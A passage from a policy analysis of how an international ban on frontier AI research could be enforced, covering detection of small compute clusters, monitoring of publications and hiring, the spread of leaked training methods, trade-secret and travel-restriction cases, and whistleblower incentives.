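| 20-fold | 9 months | 2.1 years |

Once a model can be trained on 1,000 chips, satellites can no longer reliably pick out the site. Once sixteen chips are enough, the owner does not have to declare the cluster, and reviewing training code no longer serves a purpose for that model. Even a partly effective research ban would lengthen the time it takes to reach these thresholds.

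A secret discovery could make small clusters dangerous sooner than inspectors expect. Inspectors choose which clusters to monitor based on the methods they know about. If a covert group found a method that needed a hundredth of the compute, it could make dangerous use of a cluster considered harmless, and inspectors would have no public evidence that they should lower the monitoring threshold.

Improvements in consumer hardware make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, so their confidence in tracking new chips does not cover the graphics cards in home computers. MIRI thinks most such cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects governments to revisit the question as algorithms improve. It is technically possible to recognise training on a consumer card. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified all the undisguised work when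 they included examples from the same type of card. The number of owners is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

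## What publications, code and hiring records reveal

If inspectors can't find a cluster of sixteen chips, they can look for the people who would use it. Few people can improve frontier AI, and most of them have left a public trail of papers, code and jobs. People who want to stay hidden are harder to catch, but Scher thinks monitoring public research might work against "non-covert rulebreakers", who publish banned results out of conviction or organise events about them.

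### From a paper to its authors and employers

An enforcer watching publications would first collect papers and code from journals, conference sites and public repositories. Software would sort them by subject so that analysts saw only work close to the banned topics. When something looked suspicious, the analysts would work out who did the work first and who employed them.

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, did this kind of tracing to compare companies rather than police them. They took 66,175 AI papers by authors at leading companies from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. To trace individual methods, they followed the citations in a survey of large language models back to the paper that first introduced each method. They then noted where its authors worked and which of the ten largest documented language models used the method. Of the 26 methods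 they traced to companies, 14 came from Google, five from OpenAI and three from Meta.

Sorting papers by subject worked well. The team looked for 128 known machine learning papers and found 125, though obscure papers would probably be harder to find. Identifying authors' employers was less reliable. The catalogue linked only 81 works to OpenAI, while a search of authors' stated affiliations found 236. The catalogue's entry for the paper on GPT-3, one of OpenAI's best-known models, did not mention the company. The team had to correct OpenAI's records by hand.

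Some methods had no clear origin. Cottier and colleagues left out the practice of restarting an unstable training run from a saved copy, because they suspected many developers did this without reporting it. An enforcer who relied on papers would miss many small improvements like this.

Later studies show that analysts can work on a much larger scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for citations that language models had invented. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the PDF files of conference papers, which may avoid catalogue errors. But these studies sort papers by employer or check their references, whereas an enforcer under the draft treaty would have to judge whether a paper "significantly" raises general capability. A classifier that reliably recognises AI papers could still be poor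 at making that judgement.

The volume of papers is still manageable. Researchers published 919,486 AI papers in 2025, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have about 9,200 harmless papers to read a year, or 25 a day. At half an hour each, this would take about three people. A false alarm about a paper also has no effect on its author if the analyst reads it and takes no further action.

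Public code is harder to sort because it often comes without a summary of what is new. Repositories usually record who made each change and when, though the name may be a pseudonym. Scher and colleagues report that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had around 100 million users in 2023, and that Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, had 8 million in April 2025. Analysts could compare new code with a record of known methods, as inspectors would for training runs on declared clusters.

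### How nuclear inspectors use scientific papers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already reads scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work, and Scher thinks its practice "can cleanly adapt" to public AI research. The agency once checked only whether states' declarations were correct. *Introduction to the JNMM Special Issue* recounts that the agency later set out to judge whether they were also complete, which meant looking for undeclared activities. Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018), in *Open Source Analysis*, call detecting such activities historically the most challenging area of the non-proliferation regime, and they think public information could become the main source for this work.

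*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors open sources. A program called the Open-Source Information System continuously gathers material from the web, and analysts review, tag and annotate it. They also search for scientific papers that bear on a state's declared activities. Subject experts check the findings before anyone combines them with inspection results. The agency has tested software that ranks new documents by relevance and assigns them to a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for it.

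Papers can also show who works with whom. In *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014) used software to map research partnerships within and between countries, so that analysts could compare them with what each state had declared. They included patents because inventors often file one before publishing anything else.

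This approach would carry over to AI less well than Scher suggests. Much nuclear research is legal, so scientists go on publishing it, and a paper on reactor chemistry may point to a laboratory that the state forgot or declined to declare. Inspectors can then visit the laboratory and look for nuclear material. In AI, a paper describing a banned method is itself the violation, and anyone who reads it can use the method. The IAEA can also compare papers with a state's declaration. An AI inspectorate could do this only if organisations had to register their research plans, as Scher proposes for those at high risk of doing banned work.

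Above all, a ban would stop most of the papers from being published. Once publishing the work is a crime, only people who do not mind being found will still publish it. Scher also proposes reviewing permitted papers before publication. This would catch authors who had included banned research by mistake, but not covert projects, which would submit nothing.

Papers published before the ban would still be of some use to an enforcer, because they name people who knew how to improve training, and often their colleagues and employers. The enforcer could build a list of specialists from these papers, much as Cottier and colleagues traced 26 methods to their origins, and use it to decide whom to contact. The list would become less useful each year as people left the field and others taught themselves from the same papers.

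### Flerov and the missing papers

An absence of papers can be evidence too. In the spring of 1939 some physicists, worried about nuclear weapons, began trying to keep work on chain reactions out of the journals, and a little over a year later their self-censorship was fairly complete. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who according to the Nuclear Museum had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, searched foreign journals for work on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that both sides were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

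Flerov was right about the Americans and the British, but Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported their efforts before his letter, shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the state recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The silence suggested that a programme existed, but not where the laboratories were or how far they had got.

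His inference worked because fission had been a busy subject and physicists had every reason to publish. Without a secret programme, the silence would have been very odd. Probability theory expresses this as a rule for updating the odds:

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a secret project ÷ chance of silence if there is none).

Suppose an analyst in 1942 thought a secret programme was 10 percent likely, then saw that researchers had published nothing. If that silence was 90 percent likely with a programme and 5 percent likely without one, it was 18 times as likely with a programme. The odds of a programme would rise from 1:9 to 2:1, or about 67 percent. Silence is weaker evidence about an AI company that rarely publishes its best work anyway. If silence is 90 percent likely with a banned project and 80 percent likely without one, the same analyst's estimate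 would rise only from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

Under a ban, an analyst would learn even less from researchers' silence on the forbidden topic. Researchers who obey the law and those who continue in secret would both stop publishing on it, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

Silence on permitted topics could still be a sign of secret research. If ten specialists in efficient training said they had moved to medical imaging and none of them published a paper on it in three years, an analyst might want to know what they were doing. The co-author maps that the IAEA tested would help to identify groups who stopped publishing at the same time. But some of the ten would have moved to companies that don't publish, and a careful project could put its members' names on routine papers as cover. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that false information, including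 in the scientific literature, can compromise this sort of analysis. Parada and colleagues add that generative AI can fill public sources with fakes, and it would presumably make cover papers easier to produce too.

### What frontier companies publish now

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that leading companies already publish so little that a lack of papers from them doesn't mean much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author had dropped notably since its peak between 2018 and 2021. It suggests that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research, which would reveal little about how they build their products. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found that the number of industry-funded conference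 papers declined after 2020. It attributes this partly to companies choosing quicker and cheaper outlets, so analysts may still be able to read some of the missing work elsewhere.

In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, a team led by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis examined 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion each. Herald Business reports that 166 of them had never led a research paper, and that the whole group led 950 AI papers in 2025, about one in a thousand worldwide. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, of whom eight had written five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The sample leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Microsoft, which still publish a great deal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that those two had more papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose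 models behind most current AI products, than any other institution.

The companies have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping quiet. Grasso's *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (2026) reports the view that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little by revealing an advance. Google patented part of the transformer, yet the whole industry uses it for free. Many companies now announce models in blog posts and technical reports instead of research papers, and these can contain little detail. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent, with little disclosure of how developers trained them. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic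 also wanted control over what independent evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets.

Because developers keep some of their methods secret, a ban that began now would start with large gaps in the public record of frontier methods and who invented them. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues already had to exclude GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 from their count because the developers had not said which methods the models used.

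Grasso reports that Chinese AI companies publish more consistently than American ones, so a sudden silence from one of them before a ban took effect would be more informative, and rivals might reasonably ask why. Universities publish the most. In the study of foundation-model papers, 611 academic institutions produced 4,851 papers and 163 companies produced 1,425. University groups can afford small-compute research, so a change in what they publish might reveal something that a company's silence would not. The best time to look is before the ban, while publishing is still normal.

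### What hiring records can add

A project that publishes nothing still needs researchers, and hiring them can leave records. Article IX of the draft treaty suggests monitoring the employment of researchers who have worked on restricted topics or work on closely related ones. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website would also cover their whereabouts. Inspectors could use job advertisements, professional profiles, visas and payroll records.

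Job advertisements are the easiest hiring records to collect, but they are also the easiest to avoid, since a company that wanted ten specialists in training methods could approach them privately. Profiles on professional networks are self-reported, and anyone can leave an old entry in place. Visa records are more reliable because officials check them, but they cover only people who cross a border. Governments can also use visas to move experts out of reach of a dangerous employer. In 1992 the United States offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

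Payroll and tax records are probably the best evidence of who employs whom, but they do not show what employees work on. A company could hire a specialist to maintain its customer service software and then assign her to banned research. When the violator is a state, the government running the secret project also keeps the records, and it could list the whole team as employees of a weather service. Foreign inspectors would therefore need evidence that the state did not control. Scher suggests financial intelligence, which might detect payments for staff or rented chips, but he does not estimate how often it would succeed.

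Employment data should be most useful for detecting a project that has to recruit dozens of people quickly, since several well-known specialists leaving for the same obscure employer would be hard to explain. It would be almost useless for detecting two friends who keep their day jobs and run experiments in the evening. It would also be hardest to interpret just after a ban, when thousands of researchers would lose their work and change jobs within a few months, nearly all of them for innocent reasons.

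### How many innocent people a screen would flag

Deciding whom to watch requires knowing who could do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the people credited on six major models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, for a total of 2,708. They then raised the figure to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not give enough detail. This method depends on companies continuing to publish their employees' names. A much smaller group may matter most. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget of computing power to build a frontier model.

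The wider groups are far larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the main makers of AI hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that single-digit millions to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They base this partly on the 4.8 million students who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course.

Suppose inspectors combine publications, job changes and payments into one screen that correctly flags 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. That would be impressive for such indirect evidence. If a group of N people contains V violators, then

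innocent people flagged = 0.01 × (N − V)

violators flagged = 0.9 × V.

The table assumes each group contains 20 violators, of whom the screen finds 18. It also assumes 20 million people have basic skills, and includes a less accurate screen that wrongly flags 5 percent.

| Group | People | Innocent people flagged, 1% error | Innocent people flagged, 5% error | Violators among those flagged, 1% error |
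|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 | 250 | 26% |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 | 3,500 | 2.5% |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| People with basic AI skills | 20 million | 200,000 | 1 million | 0.01% |

Screening the smallest group would give inspectors 68 names, and about one in four would be a violator. They could talk to all 68 in a few weeks. Among conference attendees, about one flagged person in 40 would be a violator, which is enough to justify a few questions but not a home search. Screening 20 million people would flag about 11,000 innocent people for each violator found.

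A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Two independent tests of this quality would wrongly flag seven of the 70,000 attendees and still find 16 of the 20 violators. In practice, the mistakes would overlap. A researcher who left AI to care for a parent would stop publishing, change her employment status and perhaps live on money from relatives, and each of these would make her look more like a violator.

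Repeating the screen adds to the harm. If it wrongly flagged a new random 1 percent of innocent people every year, nearly one in ten would be flagged at least once within a decade, or about 480 people even in the group of 5,000. Some would lose a job offer or a visa as a result, and their colleagues would have less reason to cooperate with inspectors.

Governments could avoid most of these errors by watching only the 5,000, but they would miss a talented student or someone working outside deep learning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such work might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A narrow watch list is most useful while progress depends on the experience of people already known to the field.

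### Keeping researchers in other work

Governments could also offer the specialists other work. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began paying former Soviet nuclear researchers to do peaceful work, so that they would not have to sell their skills to another country's weapons programme. It grew out of the American Nunn-Lugar programme, begun in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons of mass destruction. Scher and colleagues cite the Center as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and for using incentives alongside penalties.

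A funder knows who is working on a project, expects reports and notices when someone disappears. Researchers also have a reason to stay in touch with a funder that they would not have with an inspector. This makes the Center a more attractive model than a screen run on payroll data. But Scher and colleagues do not measure how many scientists would otherwise have gone to work for a hostile state, and the Center's success depends on that number. The number of scientists it paid is not a substitute, because many of them might have stayed at home anyway.

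AI researchers also differ from the Soviet scientists, who needed the money because their state had collapsed. Leading AI researchers are well paid and could find lawful jobs without help, so those most tempted to continue might care more about the work than the salary. The expense need not be an obstacle. Supporting all 5,000 technical staff at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year, and supporting 70,000 people would cost $21 billion. Anthropic's revenue alone had reached $30 billion a year by April 2026, according to Anews.

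Salary and grant records also don't show what researchers do in their own time. A nuclear weapons scientist could do little at home without a laboratory and nuclear material, but an AI researcher with a grant for medical imaging could work on scans by day and run a banned experiment in the evening, using a cluster small enough to be legal. The grant reports would be accurate, and neither the funder nor the tax office would see anything wrong.

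## Whether a method can be contained once it is found

An enforcer who fails to prevent a discovery can still try to stop it from spreading. A researcher who finds a better training method on a cluster of legal size may at first be the only person who knows it. That lasts until the researcher shares the method or someone else finds it.

### What each route carries

A research paper describes the idea, the main design choices and the test results, which is often enough for a competent group to rebuild the method. It seldom describes the attempts that failed. Released code adds the exact details. Anyone who downloads a model can see its design, because running it requires knowing how its parts fit together, but they cannot see how the developer trained it or on what data. Other developers can still distil the model, which copies some of its abilities without teaching them the method behind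 it.

People reveal less in a conversation, but they may reveal the most valuable information: which of many plausible ideas worked. People who change employers also bring their experience of what failed and how to fix it. Thieves can take documents in bulk, including plans for equipment that nobody could describe from memory.

Some methods take a lot of compute to discover but can be stated in one sentence. The Chinchilla rule, for example, is that developers should increase the training text in proportion to the size of the model. Its inventors used about 10^23 FLOP to establish it, but a reader can learn it in a few seconds.

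Practical know-how is harder to pass on. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Published articles alone were not enough, and the only laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. Large AI training runs involve similar know-how, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to rescue a run that becomes unstable. A new team may need months to learn it.

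A small-compute discovery is usually closer to the Chinchilla rule than to the laser. A few people tested it on a few chips, so another small group can repeat the test. Software also contains more of the know-how than a laboratory article does, because the code is the working apparatus. Some small-compute methods, such as FlashAttention, take rare programming skill to develop, but anyone can copy the finished code.

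The discoveries that a ban on small-compute research most needs to contain are therefore the hardest to contain. Know-how for large runs is easier to protect, and it would fade during a long halt as experienced staff moved to other work.

### How quickly competitors catch up

The best available evidence on how quickly methods spread compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for cyber tasks and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

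*How far behind are open models* sets a series of scores on each of 17 benchmarks and measures how long after a closed model an open one first reached each score, giving about 110 comparisons. The lag was about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, as on public ones. The paper suggests that open-model developers may train partly to the public tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

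| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, one model in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

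These figures measure capability, which depends on compute, data and imitation as well as method, so they don't show how long a method stays secret. A competitor may learn a method months before it releases a model that uses it, because training takes time. It may also match the leading model's score by distilling that model, without learning how the leader trained it.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods, better data and imitation could each explain part of the difference in compute.

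The companies that catch up within months also have large clusters. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the compute that the draft treaty would allow for any training run, and sixteen H100s would need more than 11 years to repeat that training. Under a treaty, a covert group could learn a method as quickly as Moonshot does now but would need much longer to build a comparable model.

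The lag also limits what one country can gain by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### Finding the same method twice

Competitors have also reproduced methods that the inventor never published. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company described the general approach but kept the details secret. After 4.3 months, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and published its method. Moonshot described a similarly trained reasoning model the same week. R1 passed several of the scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, although according to *Is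 the gap between open and closed models growing?* it did not fully catch up. An earlier open model, Llama 3, had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

OpenAI's release showed competitors that the approach worked, so they could spend heavily on it with little fear that it would fail. A covert group that kept both its method and its results secret would not give outsiders that evidence.

Even so, outsiders may find the method independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately. Their list shows that this is common, but not what share of all discoveries are made this way.

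The closest parallel to a secret small-compute discovery comes from cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997. But three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, so GCHQ's secrecy delayed public knowledge of it by only four years.

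A simple model shows how leaks and rediscovery combine. Suppose k people know a method, each of them leaks it at a yearly rate ℓ, and outsiders rediscover it at a yearly rate h. If these events are independent, then

chance that the method is still contained after t years = e^(−(kℓ + h) × t).

If each insider leaks a method at a rate of 1 percent a year and outsiders rediscover it at a rate of 10 percent a year, a method known to five insiders has a 47 percent chance of staying contained for five years. If a research ban cuts the rate of rediscovery tenfold, the chance rises to 74 percent. With fifty insiders, the same cut raises the chance only from 5 percent to 8 percent, because most of the risk then comes from leaks. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured either one for AI, but the comparison suggests that a research ban protects a secret best when very few people know it.

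### When researchers change employers

Economists have studied how knowledge spreads when staff change employers, mostly in industries that rely on patents. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found in 1999 that semiconductor engineers who moved between companies helped spread knowledge within their region. Governments can slow such moves by enforcing non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for a time. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there became less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still did not enforce them. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

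California, where several leading AI companies are based, voids noncompete agreements, so companies there rely on trade-secret law instead. Federal courts received 1,552 new trade-secret cases in 2025, a record, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI tested how far that law reaches when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Eight xAI engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and xAI accused two of them of taking source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that California courts do not treat possession of a secret as misappropriation, or assume that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what the old employer taught them.

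By the end, the case depended on one recruiting talk in which Xuechen Li, one of the engineers, allegedly disclosed how xAI had used reinforcement learning to train its Grok 4 model. Lin ruled that even if Li had disclosed this, OpenAI had only received the information passively, which is not enough to make a company liable. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reported that she dismissed the case on 15 June and barred xAI from filing it again. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees.

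Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 with more specific allegations. It claims that a former engineer used a security flaw to download dozens of files after leaving the company, and that OpenAI asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If Apple does better than xAI, it will be because files and hardware leave evidence that a spoken idea does not.

Trade-secret law would do little to contain a banned method. It allows a company to interview a job applicant and keep what it learns. It also relies on the secret's owner to sue, and a group that broke the law to make a discovery could hardly ask a court to protect it. A ban would need a stricter rule requiring anyone who receives a restricted method to report it and not use it.

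### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Criminal law reaches further, but the main recent case involved a very different kind of secret from a method. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for nearly a year. There were more than 1,000 files, according to a 2025 indictment cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and they described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer.

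Ding then founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents on Google's platform of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he promoted the company in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. The standard range was zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over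 US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding needed a thousand files because he was taking know-how for large clusters, and prosecutors used those files as their evidence. An employee could have taken the Chinchilla rule to a competitor without copying anything. The prison sentence would also be a weak deterrent against taking a method that might be worth billions of dollars, though a treaty could set heavier penalties.

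### Limits on travel

China has begun to restrict AI researchers' travel. In 2025 its officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some of them at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any foreign trip, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. Beijing had long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists. In September 2026 InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too.

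A regulation that took effect on 15 September also lets Chinese officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger national, industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for these bans, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026). ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) reports that officials may keep a ban secret from the person if telling them could harm national security or a criminal investigation. A trade lawyer cited in Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks* said that the phrase "may endanger" leaves officials considerable discretion. China's internet regulator says the measures do not target ordinary travellers.

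Such limits would help a research ban most by keeping experts from moving to a country where the work was still legal. Including families makes defection harder, because a researcher who defects alone must leave them behind. But a travel ban does not stop anyone from sending a short description of a method abroad. It may also encourage ambitious engineers to emigrate early in their careers, before officials consider them important. China uses its restrictions to keep its technology from rivals while its companies continue to develop it. The restrictions therefore show that a state can keep its researchers at home, but they are not evidence that it can stop their research.

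### Which tools would slow the spread

Scher proposes reviewing work by high-risk organisations and researchers before publication. This would work mainly on people who want to obey the law, since a determined violator would post the method under a false name. Inspectors could use automated classifiers to avoid long delays. American law goes further with nuclear weapons designs, which it treats as secret from the moment someone creates them. Review would fit AI research poorly at first, because computer scientists often develop their work in public code repositories, where anyone can read it before a paper exists. Scher says this practice would have to change for high-risk work. Inspectors would also have to review talks and drafts, since colleagues can learn a method from either.

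The draft treaty's secure channel for accidental discoveries also depends on honest researchers. They must recognise that a result is restricted and believe that reporting it will not end their careers, so governments would probably have to offer immunity and some private form of credit. Inspectors could also add each reported method to their records and recognise it if it later appeared in the code for a large training run. If two unrelated laboratories reported the same method, inspectors should assume that a covert project could find it too.

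Governments could restrict the sharing of methods with foreign nationals. American export rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but they exempt permanent residents and most published research. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he began copying files, so such a rule would not have covered him. These controls also fit an international ban poorly, because they are meant to protect one country's lead and a banned method is just as dangerous when a citizen has it.

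When companies keep their methods secret, they withhold them from both honest competitors and violators. Scher thinks that if leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on open research, which may be several months behind. But such secrets are hard to keep, and a state that had already stolen some could secretly build on them.

| Tool | Law-abiding researchers | Determined violators |
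|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Slows spread considerably | Little effect |
| Secure reporting of accidental discoveries | Slows spread if researchers trust it | No direct effect |
| Controls on sharing with foreign nationals | Slows spread across borders | Small effect, through fear of prosecution |
| Company secrecy | Slows spread by months | Slows spread by months, less for a state with good spies |
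| Travel limits | Prevents moves abroad | Prevents most moves abroad, but not messages |

Scher concludes that keeping existing algorithms and data secret would delay covert projects at first but would give no ongoing assurance that they had made no progress. Even perfect secrecy would have this weakness. In 1976 GCHQ could have confirmed that nobody had leaked Cocks's method and still not have known how close the researchers in Massachusetts were to finding it.

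## Whether insiders would report a secret project

Anyone who takes part in a banned experiment knows what the chips were for, which satellite images, power readings and journal searches can't reliably show. If the sceptics are right that inspectors cannot find a cluster of sixteen chips, the people who use it are the best remaining lead. Defenders of a ban also rank insiders first as a source of evidence. Scher notes that whistleblowing intrudes little on other people and is hard for a government to turn against its opponents. Scher and colleagues would also use whistleblowers to locate hidden chips. An address from a tip would help inspectors choose where to use their limited number of visits.

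*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by exposing it. Governments can try to make secret research more defectible by reducing the harm to insiders who report it and increasing their reward.

### What an informant needs

Scher proposes secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. Anonymity protects an employee of a large company better than a member of a five-person team, whose colleagues would have few people to suspect. The team member has also committed a crime by taking part, so a channel is of little use without immunity from prosecution.

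A ban could encourage insiders to report secret projects by borrowing a policy from American cartel law. Since 1993 the Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. Each member of the cartel then has to worry that another will confess first. The same offer could create that worry in a research team whose members don't fully trust one another, but it would let someone who had helped make a dangerous discovery go free.

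When a state runs the project, an informant cannot rely on its police, and the state may treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to informants and their families, because a government could punish relatives who stayed behind. But the promise of asylum can encourage lies. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German officials, while seeking asylum, that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he admitted inventing it. A false report could do similar harm if it led states to strike a facility under the draft treaty.

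Whoever receives a report must therefore be able to judge it and willing to act on it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) recounts that the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests between 1992 and 1997. His superiors ignored him, and the scandal became public only in 1998. An AI inspectorate would need specialists who could read training code and recognise a new method. It would also need tight security, because the best evidence of a banned method is its code, and anyone who reads the code learns the method.

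### What financial rewards achieve

Scher models rewards on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. In cases with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. It awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and 2024, according to National Law Review. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists a further $60 million for 48 people, and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives $158 million for 65 people in the following year.

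The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, of which two people sent about 12,000. Even without those, it received more than 300 tips for each person it paid. That ratio gives an idea of how much sorting the recipient has to do, though it is a poor measure of the tips' quality, because awards can come years after a tip and small cases do not qualify. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblower lawyers, AI is now causing a surge of tips. A state hiding a secret project could also flood an AI inspectorate with false tips.

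Research on fraud suggests that financial rewards lead insiders to report useful information. In a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the law often lets a whistleblower claim a share of the public money recovered, but only 14 percent in other industries. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied the effects of court rulings that strengthened or weakened the financial incentive to file such claims. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or settled a larger share of them, so the additional claims were not mostly worthless. Retaliation gives employees a reason to hesitate. Dyck and his colleagues found that, of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said their employer had fired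 them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

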